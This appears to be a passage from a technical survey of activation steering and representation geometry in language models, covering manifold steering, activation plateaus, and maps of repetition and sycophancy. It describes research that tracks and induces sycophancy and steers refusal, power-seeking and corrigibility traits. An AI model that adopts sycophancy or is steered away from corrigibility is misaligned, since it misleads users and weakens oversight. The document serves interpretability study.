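| Lowest ratios | Curved | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

The adherence score is not independent evidence for the curved path because it uses the same locally rescaled distance that determined the path. Before smoothing, the path also runs from one observed persona to the next, so any method that follows the graph should score well.

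Coherence, smoothness and human ratings do not use this distance. Three raters scored dialogues for naturalness from 1 to 5. The curved path averaged 3.91 and the straight one 3.18 for pairs with high ratios, compared with 3.72 and 3.65 for pairs with low ratios. In one example with a ratio of 1.73, the models moved from the conflict-averse pediatrician to a confrontational trial lawyer and had to respond to public criticism from a colleague. The answer halfway along the straight line both welcomed and rejected the criticism, while halfway along the curved path the persona calmly acknowledged the valid points and asked for a follow-up meeting.

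The straight line may perform worse for a reason unrelated to curvature, because the average of two vectors is usually shorter than either and so steers more weakly. Xu and colleagues also tried an arc that avoids this shrinkage, but its coherence was only 0.60, so shrinkage explains little of the gap. A graph path based on plain distances reached 0.65, which gave about half of the full improvement.

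These results are good evidence that a path through observed personas works better for some pairs and that the ratio helps identify those pairs, but they are weaker evidence about why. Two personas joined by a direct edge tend to have a low ratio, but they are also often similar, so almost any path between them would produce coherent answers. The paper does not report whether the two groups of pairs had similar straight-line distances.

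### The ratio to expect from flat data

Xu and colleagues tested their graph method on two artificial surfaces, a sphere and a rolled-up sheet. The estimated distances had rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.94 with the true distances. A rank correlation measures only whether the distances come in the right order, so it would be the same if every estimate were three times too long. The test therefore does not show that the method gives a ratio of 1 on a flat surface, and the paper has no other control that shows this.

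A rough calculation suggests that most pairs of points in a flat cloud would count as curved by the 1.2 guideline, even with plain distances for the edges. The calculation uses 2,000 random points from a bell-shaped cloud in 20 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 along every axis, and joins each point to its 110 nearest neighbours. These numbers are close to those for Llama's personas. Two typical points are about 6.3 apart and have no edge between them. The best intermediate point is near the middle of the pair but about 2.8 away from the straight line, because 2,000 points are sparse in 20 dimensions. The route then has two steps of about 4.2 each, which gives a ratio of about 1.3.

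For paths through a network's layers, the natural baseline is even further from 1. If the steps are equally long and at right angles, as in the earlier example, a model with 32 layers has a ratio of about 5.6. *The Curved Spacetime of Transformer Architectures* (2025) measures this kind of ratio for individual words. It also compares the angles between successive steps with the roughly 90 degrees expected between random directions. A similar random baseline for the ratio would make it easier to interpret.

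For two activations at the same layer, a researcher could estimate the ratio to expect without curvature by running the whole procedure, including the training of any autoencoders, on random points. These would be drawn from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance as the real activations, and there would be the same number of them. A ratio above this baseline could still have a cause other than curvature. If the activations form separate flat clusters, a path on the graph may have to go a long way round the gaps between them. *Curveball Steering* is particularly exposed to this problem because its data combine answers that display a behaviour with answers that do not.

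## How behaviour changes on the way from one activation to another

A detour ratio describes the shape of a path through activation space, but not what the network does along it. On a straight line between two activations, the output may change steadily, or it may stay nearly the same for most of the way and then change suddenly. Researchers can find out which by running the network from many points on the line. They can also track the activations a model passes through on its own, token by token, as its text shifts into a particular behaviour.

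### Mixing two prompts in fifty proportions

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took pairs of prompts that differ only in their last word. One pair begins "The house at the end of the street was" and ends with either "very" or "in". The model's top prediction for the next word is "quiet" in the first case and "a" in the second. The experiment has five steps:

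1. Run the model on both prompts and record the residual-stream activation at the last token after the first layer. Call the two activations A and B.
2. Compute the mixture A + α(B − A) for 50 evenly spaced values of α from 0 to 1.
3. Run the first prompt again, put the mixture in place of A, and let the remaining layers run.
4. Measure the distance between the resulting activation after the last layer and the one that the unaltered first prompt produces.
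5. Divide by the distance at α = 1, so that every curve starts at 0 and ends at 1.

If the output changed steadily, the curve would be a straight line with a slope of 1. For three pairs of dissimilar prompts in Qwen2-0.5B, the curve was flat near both ends and jumped sharply in between. The difference between the scores of the two top predictions followed a similar curve, so the jump reflects a change in what the model predicts. For three pairs of similar prompts, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the curve was nearly straight.

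Janiak and colleagues conclude that dissimilar prompts lie in different stable regions and that similar prompts probably share one. The second conclusion has weaker support, because the fifth step hides the size of the change. A straight curve shows that the output changed at an even rate, but the change could still be large. The contrast between similar and dissimilar pairs was smaller in the larger Qwen2 models, perhaps because more capable models make more precise predictions even for very similar prompts.

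The researchers then tested five models, with up to 7 billion weights, on 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books. The curves were steeper in larger models. They were nearly straight in untrained models and sharpened during training, though this levelled off earlier in OLMo-1B than in OLMo-7B. A median over many pairs can hide individual jumps, so the researchers also compared the steepest slope of each curve and found the same trends.

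In this larger experiment, the swap affects only the last position, so later layers still use the first passage's earlier tokens. This makes no difference for the two house prompts, whose earlier tokens are identical. For unrelated passages, however, α = 1 combines the second passage's last activation with the first passage's context, so the far end of the line is not quite the second prompt. The jumps between unrelated passages therefore show that the output changes abruptly, but not that it changes to the second passage's prediction.

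### Stable regions as behavioural modes

A stable region is a part of activation space in which small changes to the activation hardly affect the output, until they cross the region's boundary, where the output changes a lot. To see these regions, Janiak and colleagues mapped a plane through three activations in OLMo-7B and coloured each point by how closely its output resembled the outputs of those three. Before training, the colours blended smoothly. As training went on, patches of solid colour appeared and their borders sharpened.

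The regions seem to be much larger than the pieces into which neurons divide the space by switching on and off. In Qwen2-0.5B, a line between two prompts typically crossed one region boundary, while hundreds or thousands of units in the last layer changed sign.

A stable region is a behavioural mode only in a narrow sense, because the model's predictions inside it are much the same for just one token in one context. Refusing a request is a broader behaviour. Refusals can begin with different words, so they probably occupy many stable regions. Two activations in the same region could still lead to different answers a few sentences later. To show that a region corresponds to refusal, a researcher would have to let the model write whole answers from many activations in that region.

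Finlayson and colleagues studied steering between refusal and compliance and between languages. They hypothesise that steering works by moving the activation from one basin into another, and that later layers undo a push too weak to do this. They also sent spheres of activations through layers 16 to 20. Spheres with two natural activations on their surface came out with a distinctive two-lobed shape, as one would expect if the two activations lay in neighbouring basins.

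### Why the output stays flat and then jumps

Normalisation could produce part of the effect. A transformer rescales the residual stream before each layer processes it, so an activation's direction matters more than its length. If A and B are equally long and at right angles, their midpoint is 29 per cent shorter than either, and the mixture's direction changes twice as fast there as at the ends. Janiak and colleagues expect most mixtures to keep roughly the original length because the space has many dimensions, but that happens only if A and B point in similar directions.

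Several results suggest that normalisation is not the main cause. Untrained models also normalise, yet their curves are nearly straight. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, moved between activations along an arc, which avoids the shrinkage, and still found plateaus in GPT-2 Large. A version of the model without normalisation gave almost identical curves. However, that version was fine-tuned from the ordinary model, so its other parts may have learned to produce the same effect.

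The plateaus might also come from saturation of the output, because raising a token's score has almost no effect once the softmax gives it nearly all the probability. This would flatten a curve of probabilities, but both groups measured the outputs before the final softmax. Attention layers also contain a softmax. To test its role, Shinkle and Heimersheim fixed the output of every attention layer at its average along the path, which changed the curves only slightly. When they fixed the feed-forward layers in the same way, the plateaus disappeared.

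They also found that the plateaus form gradually, with each layer flattening them a little more and sharpening the jump. The feed-forward layers were most sensitive to small changes at the jump. This fits the idea that later layers correct small errors by moving an activation back towards a familiar state, but it does not show that correction is the purpose. A commenter on the original 2024 report about plateaus argued that plateaus would appear in any model that behaves correctly on ordinary text, if the correct answer does not depend on small variations in the input.

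### Sensitive directions

The case for error correction comes from superposition, the theory that a network represents more features than its activation space has dimensions by giving them directions that are only nearly at right angles. Each active feature would then cause slight false activity along many others. To compute reliably, the network would have to suppress this interference while still responding to real features.

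Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, tested two predictions of the theory on GPT-2 Small. The first prediction was that small changes to a real activation should have little effect on the output. When they turned a real activation towards a random direction, the output distribution barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees. Artificial random activations showed no such plateau. The second prediction was that the model should be more sensitive to changes along features. They used the difference between two real activations as a stand-in for a feature, and the output changed at a smaller angle in these directions than in random ones.

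Later work has cast doubt on the second result. Lee (2024) pointed out that the researchers had made the comparison directions by subtracting the original activation, so a step along them also removed part of that activation. Lee and Heimersheim introduced a baseline without this flaw in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, and Heimersheim added a note to the earlier report that the flaw might explain much of the difference.

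A related test used sparse autoencoders, which describe each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) built artificial activations from these directions in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* and found that they lacked the plateaus of real ones. Either the learned directions are not quite the model's features, or a realistic activation takes more than a plausible sum of them.

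Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, designed a stricter test. They turned activations at an early layer of Gemma-2-9B towards one direction, towards another, and towards mixtures of the two, and recorded how large a change was needed to leave the plateau. They fitted the results with the formula

(x/a)ᵖ + (y/b)ᵖ = 1

Here a and b are the amounts needed to leave the plateau along each direction alone, and x and y are the amounts of the two directions in a mixture that just leaves it. If p is 2, a mixture is as effective as a pure direction. Such a response cannot favour more directions than the space has dimensions, and superposition needs more than that. If p is larger than 2, the model is more sensitive to the pure directions than to their mixtures.

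| Directions | Median p |
|---|---|
| Average difference between prompts that differ in one concept, such as gender or tense | 2.30 |
| Sparse autoencoder directions | 2.19 |
| Directions found by searching for a large effect on later layers | 2.16 |
| Average difference between randomly paired prompts | 2.02 |
| Random directions | 2.02 |
| Main directions of variation in the activations | 1.97 |

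For the concept directions, p was also above 2 in five other models. The effect is small: with two equally sensitive directions and p = 2.3, an even mixture of the two has to be only about 5 per cent larger than a change along one of them to leave the plateau. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that the true value of p is probably higher, because their directions only approximate the model's features. In a toy network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4, and it fell to between 2.3 and 2.6 when they tilted the directions moderately away from the features.

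However, a direction with a high p is not necessarily a feature. In preliminary experiments, some of the directions found by searching for the highest p did not otherwise behave like features. The researchers also acknowledge that plateaus could arise without any correction of individual features, if the layers return activations to a low-dimensional surface where natural activations lie.

### Falling into repetition or sycophancy

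In *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) followed a model's activations from token to token through texts that become repetitive or sycophantic, rather than along a path they chose themselves. A sycophantic answer conforms to the user's stated belief or preference. They counted a text as repetitive if, after at least 50 tokens without repetition, the same ten tokens occurred three times at equal intervals within a stretch of 100 tokens.

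The researchers described each state in two ways, using neurons from feed-forward layers throughout the model:

- ACT records the neurons' activations.
- NOC estimates how much each neuron contributes to its layer's output. It multiplies the size of the neuron's activation by the size of its outgoing weights and divides by the size of the whole output.

The main text defines NOC with a sign, which distinguishes neurons that support the layer's output from those that work against it. According to an appendix, the experiments used the unsigned version above, so their results cannot be used to tell the two kinds of neuron apart.

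To draw a map for each behaviour, the researchers trained a classifier to recognise it from the neurons' values and kept the few neurons that the classifier treated as evidence for it. Across 23 models, this left between 20 and 61 neurons for repetition and between 42 and 101 for sycophancy. The two main directions of variation among these neurons became the axes of the map. The researchers coloured each part of the map by whether states with or without the behaviour were more common there, then ran a text through the model and joined the positions of successive tokens.

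In the repetition examples, the path mostly stayed in the non-repetitive area or near its border while the text was ordinary. It then moved into the repetitive area, sometimes directly and sometimes after loops and reversals, and remained there. In several examples, the move began while the model was first writing the phrase it would later repeat. Sycophantic answers took more varied paths. They often curved through the sycophantic area, and some entered it before the wording became recognisably sycophantic.

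The researchers built the map to separate the two kinds of text, so repeated text would be expected to end up in the repetitive area. The early movement is more informative, but it comes from a small set of examples. The researchers do not report how often a path enters the area without repetition following. Wang and colleagues compare repetition to an attractor, a state that draws in nearby ones. But the model also reads each repeated phrase as it continues the text, which could keep the path in place without any pull from the surrounding activations. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher could push the activation out of the area and see whether it returns.

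Interventions give better evidence that the map captures something the model uses. Strengthening the part of the activation along the map's main directions made every model tested repeat more. In several models, the effect levelled off or reversed slightly at high strengths.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether further training moves these maps. They trained Llama-3.1-8B towards or away from each behaviour using either supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example answers, or direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains it to prefer one answer to another. In the table, an overlap of 1 means the main directions stayed the same. The last two columns give the rate of repeated three-character sequences and a score for preferring sycophantic answers.

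| Training | Aim | Overlap, repetition | Overlap, sycophancy | Repetition rate | Sycophancy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | More | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Supervised | Less | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| DPO | More | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| DPO | Less | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.43 | 0.44 |

They conclude that supervised fine-tuning tends to rewrite the geometry of a behaviour, while preference training mostly changes how the model uses the existing geometry. But DPO, the preference training method, hardly changed the behaviour. The model trained to repeat more even repeated slightly less than the one trained to repeat less. The maps may therefore have stayed in place because the training had little effect. A fair comparison would need two methods that change behaviour by the same amount.

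The researchers also ran four fixed pairs of truthful and sycophantic answers through the models and plotted the paths on the base model's map. After DPO, the paths stayed mostly within the areas the base model had used. After supervised fine-tuning towards sycophancy, they moved outside those areas, and a sycophantic answer could become more likely even as its path left the sycophantic area. A map made for one model can therefore mislead researchers about the behaviour of a fine-tuned copy.

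## Steering a model along a curved path

As a model's activations move along a straight line between two points, its output often stays nearly the same for a while and then changes abruptly. A path that follows the model's natural activations might change the output more evenly. Wurgaft and colleagues tested this in May 2026 with a method they call manifold steering, which steers a language model along curves fitted to its activations. They compared the results with those of straight-line steering.

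### Fitting two curves

The model was the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers gave it four kinds of question whose answers have a known order: weekdays, months, letters and ages. A typical prompt asks what day is four days after Monday. They recorded the residual stream at the last token after layer 28, which leaves about three layers to turn the vector into an answer. They then fitted the curves as follows:

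1. Find the 64 directions in which the activations for a task vary most, and keep only those components.
2. Average the activations of all prompts with the same correct answer. For the weekdays, this turns 49 questions into seven averages.
3. Draw a smooth curve through the averages with a cubic spline, a chain of cubic pieces that join without corners. The curve is closed for weekdays and months and open for letters and ages.
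4. Average the output distributions for each answer in the same way, take square roots of the probabilities, and fit a second curve through the results.

The first curve is the activation manifold and the second is the behaviour manifold. The weekday outputs also form a loop, because the model gives most of the remaining probability to the days next to its answer. The researchers supplied the order of the averages for letters and ages, but for weekdays and months they determined it from each average's angle around the loop of activations.

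### Distances along the curves

Wurgaft and colleagues first compared distances without changing anything inside the model. For many pairs of points, they measured the distance along the activation curve, the straight-line distance between the activations, and the distance along the behaviour curve. The table shows how strongly each activation distance correlates with the behaviour distance.

| Task | Answers | Along the activation curve | Straight line |
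|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 7 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 12 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 24 | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 91 | 0.999 | 0.36 |

The researchers conclude that the two curves have nearly the same geometry. For letters and ages, however, the high correlations are almost automatic. If the 91 average activations for the ages were all equally far apart, so that 20 was no closer to 21 than to 80, a curve drawn through them in numerical order would still have about the same length between each age and the next. The distance along it from 20 to 50 would therefore be about 30 times the distance from 20 to 21. The same would be true of 91 equally distant outputs, so distances along the two curves would correlate almost perfectly, even though neither space had any order of its own. The straight-line distances would all be equal, so they would have no predictive value.

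The weekday result is more informative because the calendar order came from the activations themselves. But two evenly spaced loops with the same order would have a correlation close to 1.

### Through the middle of the circle

If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle, a straight line between two of them passes inside it. With a radius of 1, the midpoint of the line is 0.90 from the centre for neighbouring days, 0.62 for days two apart and 0.22 for days three apart, such as Monday and Thursday. The centre is equally far from all seven days, so an activation there does not indicate any particular day.

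An invented model shows the effect on the output. Each day's score is 10 times the activation's component in that day's direction, and all other words together have a fixed score of 4. On the circle at Tuesday, the softmax gives Tuesday 95 per cent and the other words 0.2 per cent. At the midpoint between Monday and Thursday, the days' scores are closer to zero but the other words' score is still 4, so the other words get 74 per cent, and Tuesday and Wednesday get 10 per cent each.

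Wurgaft and colleagues observed this kind of leak near the middle of some straight paths, where unrelated words together had more probability than any single answer. Goodfire's post about the same work, *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, shows an example with weekdays.

They also observed that probability on straight paths jumps between answers that are not neighbours, which the circle does not explain. In the invented model, Tuesday and Wednesday still lead at the midpoint between Monday and Thursday, because the line passes through their sectors of the circle. The jumps suggest that the averages also differ in directions outside the circle. Suppose each day also has its own direction that adds 4 points to its score. The midpoint keeps half of the extra points for Monday and Thursday but has none for Tuesday or Wednesday, so the leading day switches straight from Monday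 to Thursday.

### Fifty steps from one answer to another

To steer the model, the researchers placed 50 points on each path, replaced the activation at layer 28 with each point in turn, and averaged the outputs over 16 prompts. They did this for up to 50 pairs of answers per task. On the curved paths, probability moved steadily through neighbouring answers, for example from Monday to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday.

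They also measured how far the outputs strayed from natural ones. At each of the 50 points on a path, they found the distribution on the behaviour curve closest to the output and took the negative logarithm of the overlap between the two, which is called the Bhattacharyya distance. They then added up these distances to get a total for the path.

| Task | Cost, curved path | Cost, straight path |
|---|---|---|
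| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The straight paths have 2.6 to 3.0 times the cost of the curved ones. On the weekday paths, the average cost per point corresponds to a Hellinger distance of about 0.08 for the curve and 0.14 for the straight line, so neither strays very far from the model's usual outputs on average. For ages, the distances are about 0.31 and 0.49, so even the curved path often produces outputs unlike the model's usual ones.

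These results are stronger evidence than the correlations, because the model's upper layers determine the outputs at each point. Imposing an arbitrary order on the averages would not make those layers produce a smooth sequence of answers. But the comparison between curved and straight paths has several weaknesses.

The curve passes through the average activation for every answer on the way, so the model gives those answers there, as expected. The path from age 36 to age 91 includes 54 such averages, more than the 50 points tested. Steering along short straight segments through the same averages would show whether the smooth curve matters or only the averages it passes through. Wurgaft and colleagues compared the curve only with a single straight line.

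Straight-line steering also overwrites all 4,096 entries of the activation with a mixture of two averages, while curved steering changes only the 64 chosen components and keeps the rest of the original prompt's activation. Some of the difference in their results could come from this mismatch.

Averaging over 16 prompts could also hide abrupt changes on individual prompts, as with the mixtures of instruct and reasoning models. Each weekday could therefore have its own stable region, with a sharp border between it and the next.

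### From outputs back to activations

Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse. They chose a path along the behaviour curve, marked 20 target distributions on it, and searched for activations that would produce them. The search began with the straight line between the two averages and adjusted ten control points until the model's outputs were close to the targets. They then used R² to check whether the resulting path followed the activation curve, which the search had not used. An R² of 1 means that the path lies exactly on the curve.

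| Task | R², path found from outputs | R², straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The search started from the straight line, so the movement towards the curve is good evidence that the two are related. But the agreement is partial, especially for ages, and the researchers measured it only in the directions in which the activation curve extends. A path could move away from the curve in other directions without lowering its score.

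Two constraints also helped the search. It could change only 32 of the 64 components, and for every task except weekdays it included a small penalty for unusual vector lengths. Without the penalty, the search could drift towards very long activations that offered a shortcut to the target outputs. Many different activations can produce the same output, so the outputs alone do not identify the natural curve. The weekday result relied least on these constraints because it needed no penalty.

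### A grid of words and a car on a hill

The first four tasks are one-dimensional. For a two-dimensional task, Wurgaft and colleagues assigned unrelated nouns to the squares of a 5 × 5 grid and gave the model a random walk of 2,048 words, each adjacent on the grid to the previous one. The model had to learn from the prompt alone which words were neighbours. The researchers fitted a smooth surface through the average activations for the squares, using the true grid positions as coordinates.

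Moving along one coordinate of the surface shifted the predictions up or down the grid with little sideways movement, and moving along the other shifted them sideways. Steering along straight lines again made the predictions jump. A 9 × 9 grid wrapped into a cylinder gave similar results. The nouns are not arranged this way in ordinary text, so the model must have built this geometry while processing the prompt.

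The weekdays can also have a second dimension. In Llama 3.1 70B, the researchers grouped the questions by how many days the model had to add, from 1–5 up to 16–20. Larger numbers made the model less certain, and the groups formed a stack of circles. Steering around a circle kept the days in order in the first three of the four groups, with less certain answers in each successive group.

The last experiment used a small network that predicts the next video frame of a car trying to get out of a valley. The researchers fitted a curve through its average activations for different car positions. Along a curved path between two positions, the decoded pictures showed the car moving smoothly up the hill. Along the straight path, the car became blurred or ambiguous and then jumped to its destination. The fitted curve ran through all 64 entries of the activation vector, so this comparison avoids the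 mismatch found in the language tasks.

The numerical results for the video network are weaker evidence than the pictures. Distance along the activation curve correlated at 0.996 with distance in behaviour, compared with 0.06 for straight-line distance. But the researchers computed the "behaviour" from the activation's distance to points on that same curve, so an activation close to the curve counts as natural by definition. The reverse test, which recovered the curve almost perfectly, has the same problem.

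One result from the video network limits the claim that outputs lead back to the activation curve. When the researchers replaced the target with the shortest path through the space of all output distributions, the path they recovered left the activation curve. They recovered the curve only when the target already passed through natural outputs in order.

### Finding a path without labels

Fitting a spline requires the correct answer to every prompt and a decision about whether the curve is open or closed. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, also from May 2026, requires neither. Oozeer and colleagues train the encoder described earlier on about 1,000 prompts per task and search for the shortest path under its pullback metric. The researcher still has to list the words that count as answers, but does not have to label the prompts or order the words.

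The researchers tested the method on the same four tasks with the instruct version of Llama 3.1 8B. The costs in the table seem on a different scale from those of Wurgaft and colleagues, so only comparisons within the table are reliable.

| Measure | Path | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Straight | 0.101 | 0.112 | 0.026 | 0.188 |
| Cost | Spline | 0.101 | 0.115 | 0.023 | 0.208 |
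| Cost | Learned | 0.009 | 0.046 | 0.035 | 0.531 |
| Probability of target at end | Straight or spline | 5% | 13% | 6% | 14% |
| Probability of target at end | Learned | 20% | 47% | 7% | 79% |
| Share of answers in between that the path visits | Spline | 37% | 82% | 59% | 95% |
| Share of answers in between that the path visits | Learned | 63% | 50% | 28% | 14% |

The learned path stayed much closer to natural outputs on the two tasks with few answers, but did worse than both other paths on letters and ages. It gave the target answer the highest probability on every task.

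The comparison favours the learned path, as Oozeer and colleagues acknowledge. The learned path replaces all 4,096 entries of the activation, while the straight line and the spline change only 64 components. On some tasks, the straight line and the spline hardly steered the model. On their weekday paths, the most likely next word was a weekday at only 4 to 5 per cent of the points. Every encoder the researchers trained on the 64 components failed in the same way. They did not test a straight line that replaced the whole activation, so the learned path's advantage could come from replacing more of the activation instead of from the shape of the path.

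The table also bears on the earlier mismatch, because the spline and the straight line had almost the same cost when both methods changed the same 64 components. This does not refute Wurgaft and colleagues' finding, since their spline clearly moved the base model through the weekdays, but it makes a comparison with equal replacements more important.

Oozeer and colleagues leave open why the learned path does badly with many answers, though they suggest that the encoders may need more training. The metric is another likely reason. As in the earlier example with "yes" and "no", the shortest route from certainty about one age to certainty about another is about 1.11 long and blends the two ages directly. A route through all the ages in between is far longer. The learned path on ages had an output length of 1.10 and visited few intermediate ages, so the search seems to have found roughly the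 shortest route. Weekday outputs overlap more, which makes the route through neighbouring days relatively short.

### Beliefs about a stream of numbers

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) had compared curved and straight steering a few months earlier in *The Shape of Beliefs*, using a task with an exact right answer. They gave Llama 3.2 1B a long list of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched that distribution. They describe this as the model's belief about the distribution's mean and standard deviation.

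They varied the mean from 300 to 700 while keeping the standard deviation at 100, and the average activations formed a curve. Varying the standard deviation instead gave a second curve, roughly at right angles to the first. They call these curves belief manifolds. They steered activations after the last layer from a mean of 300 towards 700. Steering along a straight line made the predicted distribution much wider as its mean approached 500. Steering along a spline through the average activations moved the mean while the standard deviation stayed close to 100.

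An independent researcher later repeated the experiment with the same model and obtained both results, but could not match the paper's figures in a related analysis of linear classifiers trained to recognise each mean. The paper reported a much higher similarity between interpolated and trained classifiers than the researcher found, even with the original code. This does not affect the steering result, which uses average activations.

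The widening is surprising because averaging two activations after the last layer roughly averages their scores. If the outputs were exactly normal distributions with means of 300 and 700 and a standard deviation of 100, averaging the scores would give a normal distribution with a mean of 500 and the same standard deviation, so the straight line would work without any widening. The widening probably occurs because the model's outputs are not exactly normal, for example in the tails, where probabilities are tiny and hard to get right.

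A wide distribution can also be natural for this model. When Sarfati and colleagues changed the mean of the numbers from 300 to 700 partway through a prompt, the model's own predictions also became wider. Their mean adjusted quickly, but their width took about 300 tokens to return to normal. The spline therefore produces the change the researchers wanted, a new mean with the same width, but does not follow the route the model takes when the evidence changes.

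### Shorter vectors as a rival explanation

Straight lines might fail because averaging shortens the vector, which could make the middle of the path unnatural. This would be a simpler explanation than curvature. The vector shrinks less when the two ends share a larger component. For example, if the centre of the weekday circle is two radii from the origin, in a direction perpendicular to the plane of the circle, the midpoint between Monday and Thursday is about 10 per cent shorter than either end.

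Differences in vector length cannot explain the result of Sarfati and colleagues, because they steered after the last layer, where a final rescaling step removes such differences before the model computes its scores. Wurgaft and colleagues steered about three layers earlier, so length could play some part there, since whatever the remaining layers add has a larger relative effect on a short vector.

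Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, studied the direction and length of activations separately in seven language models with 1 to 70 billion weights. They steered for truthfulness, sentiment and low toxicity by adding a vector to the activation. Simple classifiers recognised these concepts about as well from the activation's direction alone as from the whole activation, but did little better than guessing from its length alone. Restoring the original length after adding a fixed vector made little difference to the results.

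Length mattered more when the steering was strong. Aparin and Gaintseva turned activations sharply towards a concept, then varied the length of the resulting vector without changing its direction. Making the vector 20 per cent longer than the original reduced perplexity by a factor of about 1.8, so keeping the original length did not give the most fluent text. The concept scores changed by no more than about 2.5 percentage points.

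These experiments added vectors rather than interpolating between averages, so they are only indirect evidence about the weekday paths. The persona experiments of Xu and colleagues are more similar, and avoiding the shrinkage there closed little of the gap between straight and curved paths. Shrinkage is probably a small part of the problem, but confirming this for the weekdays would take a direct test, such as stretching each point on the straight line to the length of the corresponding point on the curve and running the model again.

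### From weekdays to refusal

Weekdays, ages and grid positions are unusually convenient test cases because the concept is also the answer, each answer is a single token, and the researcher knows the correct order in advance. Wurgaft and colleagues have not tested more abstract behaviour such as refusal, sycophancy or persuasion, which they say may require a different kind of geometry.

Refusal poses a basic problem for their method because there are only two averages, one for refusing and one for complying, and the smoothest curve between two points is a straight line. To fit a curve that bends, a researcher would need prompts that produce intermediate behaviour, such as partial answers or answers with warnings, and a way to order them. The method of Oozeer and colleagues doesn't require an ordering, but it needs a list of answer tokens, which would be hard to draw up for refusals. With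 either method, the researcher would also have to judge whole answers instead of the next token.

The closest results are the persona paths and *Curveball Steering*, which steered traits such as power-seeking and corrigibility with mixed success. *Why Steering Works* (2026) applies a related idea to steering in general. It assumes that a model's abilities decline as steering pushes activations away from natural ones, but does not specify the shape of the natural region. Even if that assumption is right, refusal and compliance may not lie on a curve, and a curved path between them may not work better than a straight one.

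## What curved and straight paths show about how concepts are encoded

Steering along a straight line between two weekdays or two ages often skipped the answers in between, while steering along a fitted curve passed through them. Results like these support an argument against the linear representation hypothesis:

1. If a network encodes a concept along one direction, the straight line between two of the concept's values passes through the values between them.
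2. For some concepts, it does not.
3. The network therefore does not encode those concepts along one direction.

The argument is valid, but its first premise depends on an assumption about what else the activations contain, and its conclusion rules out less than it may seem to. One counterexample would refute the strong version of the hypothesis but not the weak version.

### What lies between two points

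Suppose a model stores temperature as an amount s along one direction, with s = 0 for cold, 1 for mild and 2 for hot, and nothing else in the activation depends on temperature. The midpoint between cold and hot is then the same vector that the model produces for a mild temperature. If the upper layers normally turn that vector into "mild", they also do so when a researcher inserts it. The straight path from cold to hot therefore passes through "mild", however non-linear those layers are.

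The output can move in steps even when the encoding is straight and evenly spaced. For example, if the scores for cold, mild and hot are 0, 10(2s − 1) and 10(4s − 4), the softmax gives "cold" 99 per cent at s = 0.25 and "mild" 99 per cent at s = 0.75. A plateau followed by a jump is therefore not evidence of a curved encoding, but a skipped answer is.

Real activations contain more than one concept, which weakens the evidence from skipped answers. *Spokes, not a Ring* assumes that early and middle layers represent the day of the week and that late layers represent the word the model is about to produce. Wurgaft and colleagues steered at layer 28 of 32. If each answer has its own direction there, a straight path can skip answers even if an earlier layer stores the concept along a line. Skipping at a late layer shows that the whole activation does not vary along one direction, but the concept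 itself might still do so.

### One direction or several

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, divide the linear hypothesis into two claims. The first is that every representation lies along a one-dimensional line. The second is that a model's internal state is a sparse sum of such representations, with only a few active at once. They dispute only the first claim.

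Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, write the broader version as

activation = Σ ρ_f v_f

The sum runs over the features present in the input. For each feature f, ρ_f is its strength and v_f is a vector of length 1 inside a flat subspace reserved for that feature. If v_f never changes, this is the ordinary hypothesis with one direction per feature. If v_f can rotate within a plane, its possible positions form a circle. The curved weekday circle lies in a flat plane, so the argument from straight paths does not refute the broader hypothesis.

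Some features with several dimensions are bundles of simpler ones. Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation and shift splits it into either independent parts or parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude are roughly independent, so a feature for location would be reducible. The coordinates of points on a circle, by contrast, depend on each other. If the radius is 1, a horizontal coordinate of 1 forces the vertical coordinate to be 0. Among 1,000 groups of features in GPT-2, the groups for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a combined score for irreducibility.

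The broader hypothesis is hard to refute. Any seven points, such as those for the weekdays, lie in a flat space of at most six dimensions, so a defender can always enlarge the subspace to fit. For example, Modell and colleagues found that the weekday and month loops in Mistral 7B also vary along a third dimension, which two-dimensional plots don't show, and a defender could add that dimension to the subspace. The hypothesis is informative only if the subspace has far fewer dimensions than the concept has values, or if it is nearly at right angles to the subspaces of other features.

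Straight paths test whether the points between two natural activations are also natural, not how many dimensions there are. For example, a straight line between two points in a filled disc stays inside the disc, which has two dimensions, but a straight line between two points on a circle in the same plane leaves the circle immediately. A straight path that works can therefore occur with one dimension or many.

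### Curves built from sparse features

A curve and a sparse set of straight directions can describe exactly the same activations. A sparse autoencoder adds up straight directions with weights that are never negative. Four such directions in a plane, pointing east, north, west and south, can rebuild a whole circle. For example, the point 30 degrees north of east is 0.87 times east plus 0.50 times north, and no point needs more than two of the four directions.

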